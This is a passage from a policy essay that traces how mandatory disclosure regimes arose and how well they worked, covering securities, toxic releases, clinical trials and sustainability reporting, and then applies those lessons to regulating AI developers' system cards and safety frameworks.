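Businesses objected to the details of compulsory disclosure more than to the principle. Seligman (1983), in *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System*, found that virtually none of the New Deal-era critics questioned the need for it. They first attacked the right to sue, which Congress amended in 1934, and then the waiting period before a sale and the treatment of small securities issues. Companies had been signing listing agreements and filing state forms for years, which probably made the principle easier to accept.

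#### Common accounting rules

A duty to publish profits is not much use if every company calculates them differently. Suppose two companies each earn $300 in a year before deducting wear on a $1,000 machine. One spreads the machine's cost over ten years and reports a profit of $200. The other spreads it over five and reports $100. Both figures are honest, but an investor comparing them will be misled, much like someone comparing two AI models tested with different harnesses.

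The 1934 Act let the SEC prescribe accounting methods, but the commission left most of that work to accountants. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support", and committees of accountants then wrote the principles. The profession replaced its rule-making body twice, most recently in 1973. Finance therefore had a reporting duty decades before it had a common method of measurement.

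Sommer gives the example of a 1969 SEC proposal that companies with several lines of business should report the results of each one. Opponents replied that more and more companies were already doing so voluntarily. The SEC went ahead, partly because voluntary reports followed no uniform standard and readers could not compare them. A later survey of 70 companies that broke down their earnings in their official filings found that only 45 also did so in their annual reports to shareholders, and only 33 of those breakdowns were similar to the official ones.

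#### Outside auditors

The Acts also required an independent accountant to check the figures. The case of Ivar Kreuger, a Swedish match manufacturer whose securities were popular with Americans, had shown why this was needed. After he died in March 1932, accountants went through his companies' books and found enormous invented assets.

Congress considered using government auditors. Arthur Carter, a leading accountant, argued for private ones at a Senate hearing in 1933, and when a senator asked who audited the auditors, he answered "Our conscience." Companies still choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors some reason to please them. Audit firms had no independent board to inspect them until 2002, when Congress created one after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

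### Did investors benefit?

Economists have disagreed about whether the 1933 Act helped investors since 1964, when George Stigler compared new industrial shares sold in 1923–1928 with those sold in 1949–1955 and concluded that it had done little for them. Seligman (2024) replies that Stigler's own corrected figures suggest otherwise, because the later shares did better relative to the market than the earlier ones in four of their first five years. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, and Stigler left out dividends. Hilke objects to the comparison itself, because state and exchange rules already required disclosure in the 1920s, so disclosure was compulsory in both periods.

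George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) tested whether the 1934 Act's disclosure requirements benefited investors. He divided companies on the New York Stock Exchange into the 62% that already published their sales and the 38% that didn't. The Act required more new disclosure from the second group, so if investors valued the new information, that group's shares should have risen relative to the others when the Act came in. Benston found no measurable gain and concluded that the requirements had not measurably benefited investors.

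Sommer called the evidence too narrow. Benston had also tested whether share prices moved when companies filed their annual reports with the SEC, but by then investors had known the earnings for weeks. Sommer thought the filing mattered because companies would be more careful in their first announcements if they later had to file audited figures and could be sued over them.

Average returns can also miss the effect of disclosure. When companies start to publish their sales, some may reveal good news and others bad. If half the share prices rise and half fall by the same amount, the average return is zero even though investors have learned a great deal.

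Binz and Graham avoided this problem by measuring how strongly share prices in Benston's two groups reacted to earnings. They imagined an investor who knew in advance which companies would report higher earnings, bought those shares and bet against the rest. A higher return in the three days around the announcement meant that the announcement gave the market more new information. After the Act, this return rose for companies that had withheld their sales and fell for those that had not. A second measure, how far prices move for a given surprise in earnings, also rose more for the companies that had withheld their sales.

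The improvement was immediate, but companies began publishing their sales only gradually. Binz and Graham therefore attribute it partly to other changes in the Act, such as stronger enforcement. They found larger effects in industries and states where the SEC was more active. Their results don't really contradict Benston's. They show that earnings became more informative but, as Binz and Graham acknowledge, not whether the benefit was worth the cost.

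Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found a better way to test the value of mandatory disclosure in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006). In 1964, Congress extended the 1934 rules to large companies that traded over the counter. Companies on the big exchanges had been under these rules for 30 years, so they could serve as a comparison group. Benston had no such group because the 1934 Act covered every company in his study. The researchers matched the newly covered companies with exchange-listed ones of similar size and ratio of book value to market value.

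Between the first proposal and the date the law took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points more than expected. Other events could have affected returns over that period, so the researchers also looked at the few weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. The extra return in those weeks was about 3.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that shareholders valued the mandate. Some of their gain may have come at the expense of managers and other insiders, who found it harder to enrich themselves once their companies had to report, but the researchers could not tell how much. These companies were also relatively small and obscure. The ones Benston studied were on the country's main exchange and already published a good deal, so a new rule added less. A mandate seems to have been worth more where voluntary disclosure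 was weaker.

### From Bhopal to the right-to-know law

On the night of December 2–3, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The leak killed several thousand people, and some estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that also made the chemical in Institute, West Virginia.

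Union Carbide improved the safety equipment at its Institute plant and assured residents that the plant was safe. In August 1985 the plant leaked a different mixture of chemicals and sent more than 100 people to hospital. Nobody died, but the leak weakened the argument that Bhopal was a problem of lax regulation in poor countries.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. Most of it deals with the kind of accident that had just happened. Companies must tell local officials which dangerous chemicals they store, report sudden leaks and help plan for emergencies. Section 313 instead requires manufacturers to report each year the toxic chemicals they release in the ordinary course of business, and requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to publish the results as the Toxics Release Inventory.

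An inventory of routine releases would not have prevented Bhopal. Campaigners for a "right to know" had wanted this kind of information for years, and they used the disaster to get it. New Jersey had already surveyed its factories' chemical emissions, and many states and cities already had right-to-know laws.

### One form for every plant

A plant files a separate standard form, called Form R, for each chemical. In the original system, a manufacturer with at least ten full-time employees had to report a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds a year (after a phase-in) or used more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The plant reports how much went into the air, into water and onto land, and how much it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. Everyone reports in pounds, so a reader can add up the releases of a company, a county or an industry.

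The form standardises what plants report much more than how they measure it. Under the 1986 law, a plant can use data it already has or, if it has none, reasonable estimates, so it doesn't have to install a monitor. One plant may measure what leaves its chimney while another multiplies its output by a typical emission rate, although the form includes a question about which method each used.

The total in pounds is also flawed, because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. A plant that switches from a large amount of a mild chemical to a small amount of a very toxic one will look cleaner.

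What plants must report has changed over time. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities*, a report by Congress's audit office, counted 581 chemicals covered by the requirement. It also examined a December 2006 EPA rule that let more plants submit a short certificate, Form A, instead of the detailed form. The EPA wanted to reduce the burden on companies, but Form A doesn't show how much a plant released. Congress restored the stricter rule in 2009.

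### Did pollution fall?

The EPA published the first national figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that share prices of companies in the inventory fell when the data came out. The average company lost $4.1 million in market value that day. The loss was small for a large corporation, but it shows that investors learned something new from the companies' reports, apparently about how much each company polluted. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) later found that the market's reaction varies by industry.

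In 1988, before the national figures appeared, the chemical company Monsanto responded by promising to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the companies whose share prices fell most on publication later reduced their emissions more than others in their industry.

Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases fell by about 40%. This doesn't prove that disclosure works, though the inventory's supporters often cite it as proof, because there are several other possible explanations. Nobody had kept comparable national records before 1987, so we don't know whether releases were already falling. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and an international treaty phased out several industrial solvents that damage the ozone layer. Bui notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool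 for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that existing research consisted mainly of share-price studies. Such studies can show that investors noticed the figures, but not why a particular refinery cut its emissions.

#### Checking the reports against the air

The reports may also have overstated the fall. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations measured at EPA pollution monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones.

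A mismatch of this kind can occur even when a plant reports accurately, because a monitor also picks up pollution from cars, small workshops and plants too small to report, and the wind may carry a factory's emissions away from the monitor. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a second test, based on the first digits of the numbers. In many large sets of natural figures, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. De Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports to follow a similar pattern where the monitor readings did, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not. They concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't distinguish a lie from a careless guess or a rounded number, but all three make the figures less reliable.

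Self-reported data can become more accurate. In 2001 the EPA sharply lowered the threshold for reporting lead. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) examined the figures around that change in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that reports had become more accurate, which they call a puzzle.

Reporting errors can overstate pollution as well as understate it. NACWA, an association of public wastewater utilities, circulated an evaluation which found that some companies had reported releasing acids that had been neutralised, so the correct figure was zero. Reporters at ProPublica found data that seemed to show flagrant and dangerous pollution that regulators had ignored, then discovered that none of it was true.

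EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists the agency's checks for sudden large changes, identical figures repeated over more than two years, and figures that differ from what a plant told other EPA programmes. These checks can catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a plant that consistently underestimates its emissions and reports the same figures to every programme. The inventory has no routine equivalent of the outside auditors who check company accounts.

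De Marchi and Hamilton's findings weaken the claim that pollution fell by 40%, but they don't show that it didn't fall. The most defensible conclusion is that the inventory gave investors and journalists new information and pushed some companies to cut their emissions, though nobody has measured the size of those cuts well.

### Was a disaster enough?

Earlier disasters had not produced these laws. After the financial panic of 1907, a House committee investigated the power of the big banks, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis famously argued for publicity as a remedy. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and strengthened competition law in 1914, but it did not require companies to disclose their finances to investors. A federal disclosure bill also failed in 1919.

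The record in chemicals is similar. In 1947 a ship loaded with ammonium nitrate exploded in Texas City and killed nearly 600 people, but this did not lead to a national inventory of chemicals. A toxic cloud over Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to European rules on major accidents, but not to a public register of routine emissions. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, residents' protests in 1978 helped bring about a federal law on cleaning up waste and reporting spills. India passed a broad environmental law in 1986, after the Bhopal disaster, but it did not create a public emissions register either.

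A disaster was therefore not enough to make reporting compulsory, but once a mandate existed, it could be expanded without another one. In the late 1990s, without another disaster like Bhopal, the EPA used an ordinary administrative rule to extend the inventory to power plants, mines and several other industries. According to Moulton, Sanders and Wentland, this raised reported releases in some places by as much as 800%. The 1964 amendments did follow a scandal at the American Stock Exchange and a sharp fall in share prices in 1962, but both were far smaller than the 1929 crash.

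The laws of 1933 and 1986 had working models to draw on, which the earlier attempts mostly lacked. James Landis and two colleagues drafted the core of the 1933 Act over a weekend, using English company law and two decades of state experience. Congress could draw on New Jersey's survey for the 1986 law. Legislators are eager to act for only a short time after a disaster, and a tested text is much easier to pass in that time than an idea.

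The disclosures required by both laws also had readers who could use them. Most small investors never read an SEC filing, as Sommer admitted, and William O. Douglas, who later chaired the commission, complained in the 1930s that those who most needed guidance would get little from a balance sheet. But professional analysts read the filings, and a few well-informed traders are enough to move a share price. Lawyers read them too, and Binz and Graham report that 87% of the main securities-fraud class actions filed in 2019 relied on a rule made under the 1934 Act.

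Few people would have used the inventory's figures if environmental groups and local newspapers had not publicised them. Environmental groups did much of this work. The National Wildlife Federation ranked the 500 largest polluters in 1989, and the Environmental Defense Fund later built a website where people could look up their own neighbourhood. *Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that the press covered a plant's emissions more when there were more newspapers nearby.

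Companies sometimes support a national rule to avoid having to follow many different state and local ones. In the early 1980s, chemical manufacturers faced a growing number of state and city right-to-know laws, and they backed a federal standard for warning workers about hazardous chemicals, hoping it would override them. This motive explains less about the laws of 1933 and 1986, because both left state rules in place. Congress did not exempt nationally traded securities from state registration until 1996.

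Companies that already disclose have a different reason to want a mandate. Sommer observed that companies that reported the results of each line of business could be at a competitive disadvantage to those that did not. Requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage, even if the more open companies disclose nothing new.

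## What happened where a voluntary standard came before the law?

Medical journals began requiring clinical trials to be registered in 2005, two years before Congress required it for most trials of drugs and medical devices. Companies had published sustainability reports for more than two decades before the European Union specified their contents in detail. Lawmakers in both cases had plenty of experience to learn from, but neither law has worked as its supporters hoped. In the United States, thousands of trial results are still missing and nobody has paid a fine. The EU cut back its sustainability rules before most of the companies they covered had filed a first report.

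### How did trial registration become compulsory?

If 20 trials test a drug that does nothing, about one will produce a statistically significant result by chance. If that result is favourable and journals publish only that trial, doctors will believe the drug works. In 1986 the cancer researcher John Simes compared published trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer with trials from a register that included trials whatever their results. In the published trials, patients who received a combination of drugs lived significantly longer than those who received a single drug. The registered trials showed no significant difference.

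Congress first acted in 1997, when it told the National Institutes of Health to set up a public register of trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but the law set no penalty for failing to register a trial. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, noted that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration.

This changed after a scandal over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in America as Paxil. According to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, reprinted from the magazine Undark, GlaxoSmithKline concealed results showing that the drug did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. New York's attorney general sued the company in June 2004. It settled that August for $2.5 million, a tiny sum for a drug with annual sales in the billions, and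 agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

#### The journals step in

A month after the settlement, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would not publish unregistered trials. Researchers who began a trial after July 1, 2005 had to register it before enrolling the first participant. Those with trials already under way had until September to register them.

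Editors have no legal authority over a drug company, but they decide what their journals publish. A paper in a leading journal helps a company persuade doctors to prescribe its drug, and helps an academic get promoted. The timing also mattered, because researchers had to register a trial before they knew its result. A company that stayed off the register to hide a bad result would also lose the chance to publish a good one.

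Registration also deals with the problem in Dye's model of disclosure, where readers can't tell someone with a bad result from someone who never ran a test. If a trial is on the register but its results are not, anyone can see that they are missing.

Sponsors (the companies, universities and other organisations responsible for trials) responded quickly. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran ClinicalTrials.gov, counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 that October, an increase of 73%. The journals could not have done this without a register the government had already built. They accepted only registers that were free to search, were run by a non-profit organisation and included a minimum set of facts about each trial, and according to *The ICMJE and URM*, ClinicalTrials.gov was the only one that qualified in 2004.

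#### Where the journals' rule was weak

The rule worked best where editors checked. *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications* looked at trials published in November 2010. In the committee's own member journals, 38 of 39 papers gave a registration number. In other journals that said they followed the committee's recommendations, only 95 of 190 papers did.

Many trials that gave a registration number had been registered late. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites a study of 698 trials in five of the committee's founding journals. Of these, 96% gave a number, but only 60% had been registered before they began. Late registration defeats much of the purpose, because researchers who have seen their data can change what they say they were looking for. In ten leading specialty journals, *Adherence to the International Committee of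 Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found that 10% of trials were unregistered and nearly a quarter of the rest were registered late. The unregistered trials reported favourable findings more often.

Advance registration spread slowly outside the leading journals. A review cited in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) found that the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. Later studies of particular groups found higher rates, such as 59% for rheumatology trials and 69% for Swiss trials.

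Editors also faced a difficult choice over unregistered trials. Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, pointed out that the aim of registration was to get every trial reported, and that an editor who rejects an unregistered one may help to hide it. More importantly, journals can only reject papers, so they can't do anything about a company that registers a trial, dislikes the result and never submits a paper.

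### Did the law get results published?

Congress tried to close this gap with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Sponsors of the trials it covers must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes the trial. The results are due within a year of the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the trial's main outcome.

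People disagreed about which trials the Act covered. The government settled most of these disagreements in a regulation called the Final Rule, which it published in 2016 and put into effect in 2017. Results from the first trials under the clarified rules were due in January 2018, more than ten years after the Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial whose results are late.

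*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the registry's data to identify all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9%) and either on time or late for 2,686 (63.8%). The on-time rate had been flat since July 2018.

Drug companies did better than universities. After adjusting for differences such as trial type, location and sponsor experience, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry as for sponsors that were neither companies nor the US government. The government did worst, with 31.4% of its trials reported on time. Sponsors with the most registered trials also complied far more often than those with the fewest. Much of the failure therefore looks like neglect by people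 with no staff for the job. But companies' overdue results were more likely than other sponsors' to stay missing, which is harder to attribute to neglect.

#### Newer figures

More trial results are available now than in 2019. FDA estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, reports 21.5% from an independent tracker in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. The equivalent figure in DeVito and colleagues' 2019 data was 36.2%.

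The two recent estimates differ partly because the FDA often has to check a trial's files to find out whether the law applies to it. The improvement since 2019 may also be smaller than it looks. Sponsors have had years to report overdue results from older trials, so the share of trials with results can rise even if sponsors report new trials as late as before. Neither recent estimate measures the share of trials that met the deadline.

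It is hard to say how much of this reporting the law caused. Studies from before the Final Rule found much lower rates, including one from 2015 in which 13.4% of trials reported within a year, but they counted some trials that the law didn't cover. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only about 10% of those universities' overdue trials had results in the American registry in October 2020. The American law applied to only four of the overdue trials. British universities also had less reason to use that registry, so this isn't a clean test. Still, the gap between 10% and 64% is wide enough to suggest that a legal duty increases reporting even when nobody enforces it.

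#### The enforcement record

The FDA first sends the sponsor a warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and it can impose a fine if the sponsor still does nothing for 30 days. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, or about 18 a year. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, as it stood in July 2026, lists eight recipients of formal notices and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more notices from October, to Duchesnay and Addex.

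DeVito and colleagues had found 2,487 breaches by September 2019. Their tracker lists more than $120 billion in fines that the government could have collected. No regulator would collect that much, and the total mostly reflects how quickly daily fines add up. Still, a sponsor who looks at the record can reasonably expect to pay nothing.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored them. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion.

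On March 30, 2026, the FDA tried an easier approach, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials without first proving that the law covered each one. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expected this to bring out hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders had worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania thought the agency should simply impose fines. Both could be right, since a reminder helps a university that forgot to report, while a fine matters more to a company that would prefer not to publish its results.

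Outsiders did much of the checking for compliance. The FDA doesn't track compliance publicly, so the Bennett Institute at Oxford University runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists trials with overdue results by sponsor. The site can identify these trials because the register shows when each trial ended and sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries.

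### What did the CONSORT checklist add?

Registration shows that a trial exists and what its researchers planned to measure. CONSORT, the checklist mentioned earlier, lists what the published paper should include, such as how researchers assigned patients to each treatment, how many patients dropped out and whether the researchers changed their main outcome during the trial. Medical researchers and editors published the first version in 1996 and have revised it several times, most recently in 2025. A trial can be registered without being well reported, and vice versa.

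The largest review of CONSORT's effect, by Lucy Turner, Larissa Shamseer and colleagues for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2012, pooled 50 studies covering 16,604 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 measures than those in journals that did not, but only five of these differences were statistically significant, and many of the studies were weak. Journals that endorsed CONSORT may also have already had better editors, so the checklist probably explains only part of the difference.

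Journals that endorsed CONSORT often did no more than mention it in their instructions to authors. In a project called COMPare (2019), Ben Goldacre, Henry Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial published over six weeks in 2015 in five leading journals that endorsed it. They compared the outcomes each trial reported with those its researchers had specified in advance. Of 67 trials, 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

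The checklist therefore seems to have made papers somewhat more complete without making them reliable. COMPare could find the discrepancies only because researchers had put their plans on record before they had results.

### How did sustainability reporting become law?

Sustainability reporting also began with an accident. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, investors and environmental groups formed a coalition called Ceres to press companies for better environmental conduct. In 1997 Ceres and the Tellus Institute, a research group, founded the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which published its first guidelines in 2000. The guidelines listed suggested topics, such as energy use, waste and injuries at work, and companies chose which to cover. By 2022, 96% of the world's 250 largest companies reported on sustainability and 78% used GRI's standards, according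 to the accounting firm KPMG.

Investors wanted a narrower standard. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and financial regulators, created a task force, led by Michael Bloomberg, on climate-related financial disclosures. Two years later the task force recommended 11 disclosures, including a company's greenhouse gas emissions and how it would cope with a warmer world. Thousands of organisations declared their support, but the task force's last report, in 2023, found that 58% of the public companies it reviewed had made at least five of the disclosures and only 4% had made all 11.

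By then, companies were complaining about too many competing frameworks. The foundation behind the international accounting rules set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in 2021 to write a common one. Its first two standards, published in 2023, incorporated the task force's recommendations. The board can't require anyone to use the standards, so each government decides whether to make them law.

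The frameworks also differ in what companies report: GRI covers a company's effects on the world, while the ISSB standards cover how sustainability issues affect the company's finances. A company that pollutes a river without facing any fine, lawsuit or loss of customers would have something to report under GRI and perhaps nothing under the ISSB standards.

#### The EU directive

The European Union asked companies both questions, an approach it calls "double materiality". A 2014 EU law had required large listed companies and banks to report on sustainability but let them choose the framework. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since January 2023, replaced this choice with detailed European standards. According to Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*, the standards contained well over 1,000 data points, and companies were to start reporting in stages between 2024 and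 2028. An auditor had to check each report, though less thoroughly than the financial accounts.

The retreat began on February 26, 2025, when the European Commission proposed to reduce both the number of companies that had to report and the number of data points they had to disclose. In April the EU postponed reporting by two years for every company that had not yet started. In November it gave companies that were already reporting more time for some of the hardest disclosures, on the expected financial effects of sustainability risks.

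The final directive came out exactly a year after the proposal. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Pared Back ESG Rules In The Omnibus* explains that the rules now cover an EU company only if it has more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The original rules also covered small and medium-sized companies listed on a stock exchange. Industry-specific standards, which were to be compulsory, are now voluntary guidance. In July 2026 the Commission adopted shorter reporting standards and a voluntary standard for smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026).

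Some companies had already published reports under rules that no longer apply to them, and governments may excuse these companies from reporting for 2025 and 2026. Elsewhere, the original directive had never taken effect. The Netherlands still had not written it into national law in March 2026, more than three years after it came into force (Obenhuijsen, 2026, *Sustainability Omnibus Enters Into Force On March 18, 2026*).

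The Commission presented this as relief from red tape, and a company with 300 employees had good reason to dread reporting 1,000 data points. The way the Commission reached its decision is harder to defend. In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) examined lobbying records for Transparency International EU and found that large corporations and companies with American links were over-represented in closed consultations. Transparency International campaigns on these issues, but the European Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, also found maladministration.

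Nobody can yet measure what the full directive would have achieved, but a narrower British rule offers some evidence. From 2013 the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) compared British companies' plants with those of similar European companies and found that emissions from the British companies' plants fell by about 8% more. Their figures came from the EU's carbon market, where independent verifiers already checked every plant, so the result is more trustworthy than the reported fall in American toxic releases. However, everyone measured these emissions in tonnes, and most sustainability topics have no comparable common unit.

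### What happens when the measures don't agree?

Investors who want to compare companies on sustainability often buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from specialist agencies. The agencies use company reports, news articles and other data to give each company an overall score. If the agencies agreed on what good performance is and how to measure it, their scores would be similar.

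Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance often disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.54, one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. An earlier version of the study, reported by MIT Sloan, found an average of 0.61 across five agencies. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay its debts, have correlations above 0.9.

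Berg and colleagues then sorted 709 indicators from the six agencies into 64 common categories, so that they could trace the disagreement to three sources:

- Scope, when agencies count different things. One includes lobbying and another ignores it.
- Measurement, when agencies assess the same thing differently. One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Weight, when agencies disagree about how much each thing matters.

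A made-up company shows how these add up. Agency A gives it 80 for emissions and 60 for labour practices, and averages them to get 70. Agency B agrees about emissions but uses a different indicator for labour and gives 20, which would bring the average down to 50. B also counts lobbying, where the company scores another 20, so the average of the three falls to 40. Finally, B thinks labour deserves half the total weight and the other two a quarter each:

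0.25 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 = 35.

In this example, the agencies' ratings differ by 35 points, with 20 due to measurement, 10 to scope and 5 to weight. In real ratings, Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight.

The small share for weight matters because weights are the easiest part to fix. An investor who cares more about emissions than lobbying can recalculate the total. But when two agencies look at the same company's labour practices and reach opposite conclusions, the investor can do little short of redoing the work. The researchers also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it higher in each category, so judgement affects even scores that look like separate measurements.

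These ratings mostly predate the EU directive, so compulsory reporting did not cause the disagreement, but requiring more disclosure may not reduce it. *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi, 2022) found that agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. The agencies had more material to interpret and no shared way to interpret it. Most of that disclosure was voluntary, and a law that also fixed the method of measurement might do better.

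It is less clear that anyone should standardise the ratings themselves. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that this would lock in an imperfect measure, which companies would learn to manipulate and nobody would have a reason to improve. In a later piece, also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) favours standard disclosures by companies but expects the ratings to keep diverging, because no single outcome exists to test them against. Credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay, but no comparable outcome would show whether a company should have scored 70 or 35.

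### How do the four cases compare with AI?

| | Securities | Toxic releases | Clinical trials | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The 1929 crash and the Pecora hearings | Leaks at Bhopal and Institute | The paroxetine lawsuit | An oil spill for the first standards, investor demand later |
| Earlier practice | Stock exchange agreements, plus state laws | Little voluntary reporting, some state and city laws | Registration for journals, CONSORT | GRI and the climate task force |
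| Gatekeeper | The stock exchange | None | Medical journals | None, though investors applied pressure |
| Common measure | Accounting principles, mostly written after the law | Pounds, often estimated | A standard results form, with outcomes chosen for each trial | Tonnes for greenhouse gases, little agreement elsewhere |
| Outside check | Independent auditors | EPA data checks, no routine audit | Registry staff and university trackers | Limited checks by auditors |
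| Sanction | Investor lawsuits and SEC action | Fines and citizen lawsuits | Daily fines, never imposed | Penalties set by each EU country |
| Result | More informative earnings, and gains for shareholders after 1964 | Some companies cut emissions, by an uncertain amount | 41% of results on time in 2019, and 70–79% posted eventually by 2026 | The EU narrowed the law before most companies reported |

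AI developers already have a body of earlier practice, which is the most common condition in the table. Their system cards and safety frameworks give legislators something to copy, as exchange listings and the journals' rule did. An AI regulator could also list every frontier developer on one page, whereas the FDA has to work out which of several hundred thousand registered trials the law covers. A missing system card is easy to notice because the model it should describe is on sale.

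Drug companies needed journals to publish their trial results, but AI developers have no comparable gatekeeper. A developer publishes its system card on its own website and can sell the model without one. Large business customers are the most likely substitute because they could refuse to buy an undocumented model, but they have little reason to ask about dangers to other people.

AI also resembles sustainability more than finance in how people measure it. No unit like pounds or tonnes measures how dangerous a model is, and no routine event like a loan default would show whose assessment was right. Outside testers exist, but developers usually invite them and decide what access they get, and no law gives them the position financial auditors have had since the 1930s.

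AI developers don't register their evaluations in advance. The nearest equivalent is a safety framework, in which a developer promises to run particular tests before a release, but the developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. With a public register, a developer would have to list each planned test, and what result would count as a warning, before running it. Outsiders could then check for missing results, as COMPare did with clinical trials.

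## How do voluntary AI practices become legal duties?

A legislature can copy a voluntary practice into law, or order companies to follow the policies they have published. In the European Union, a code of practice or a technical standard can help a company prove that it complies with the law. Courts can use a practice to judge whether a company was careful, and customers and insurers can refuse to deal with a company that lacks the right documents. Each route has an AI example, though some examples are only partial.

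### The routes from practice to duty

#### Laws that build on company practice

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned what the leading developers were already doing into legal requirements. The system card became the transparency report, and the safety framework became the "frontier AI framework". Opponents can't easily call a duty impossible when several companies already perform it. The drawback is that the law's requirements are based on what those companies were comfortable publishing.

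SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to keep the promises they make in their own frameworks. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the duty as a requirement to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. For example, a developer's framework might say that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. The developer would then break the law by skipping the test, although no law requires the test of developers that haven't promised it.

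Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This is more worrying once those commitments are enforceable, because developers then have a reason to promise less.

#### Codes and standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model providers in broad terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't have the same duties but must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

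A harmonised standard has a stronger effect. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission formally accepts one, the law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Toy safety rules have worked this way for decades. If a manufacturer follows the standard on small parts, an official who thinks its toy is unsafe has to show why the presumption is wrong.

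The nearest AI example is a draft standard on quality management, which went out for public comment in October 2025. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not frontier models. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the code until there is a harmonised standard for those models.

#### Courts

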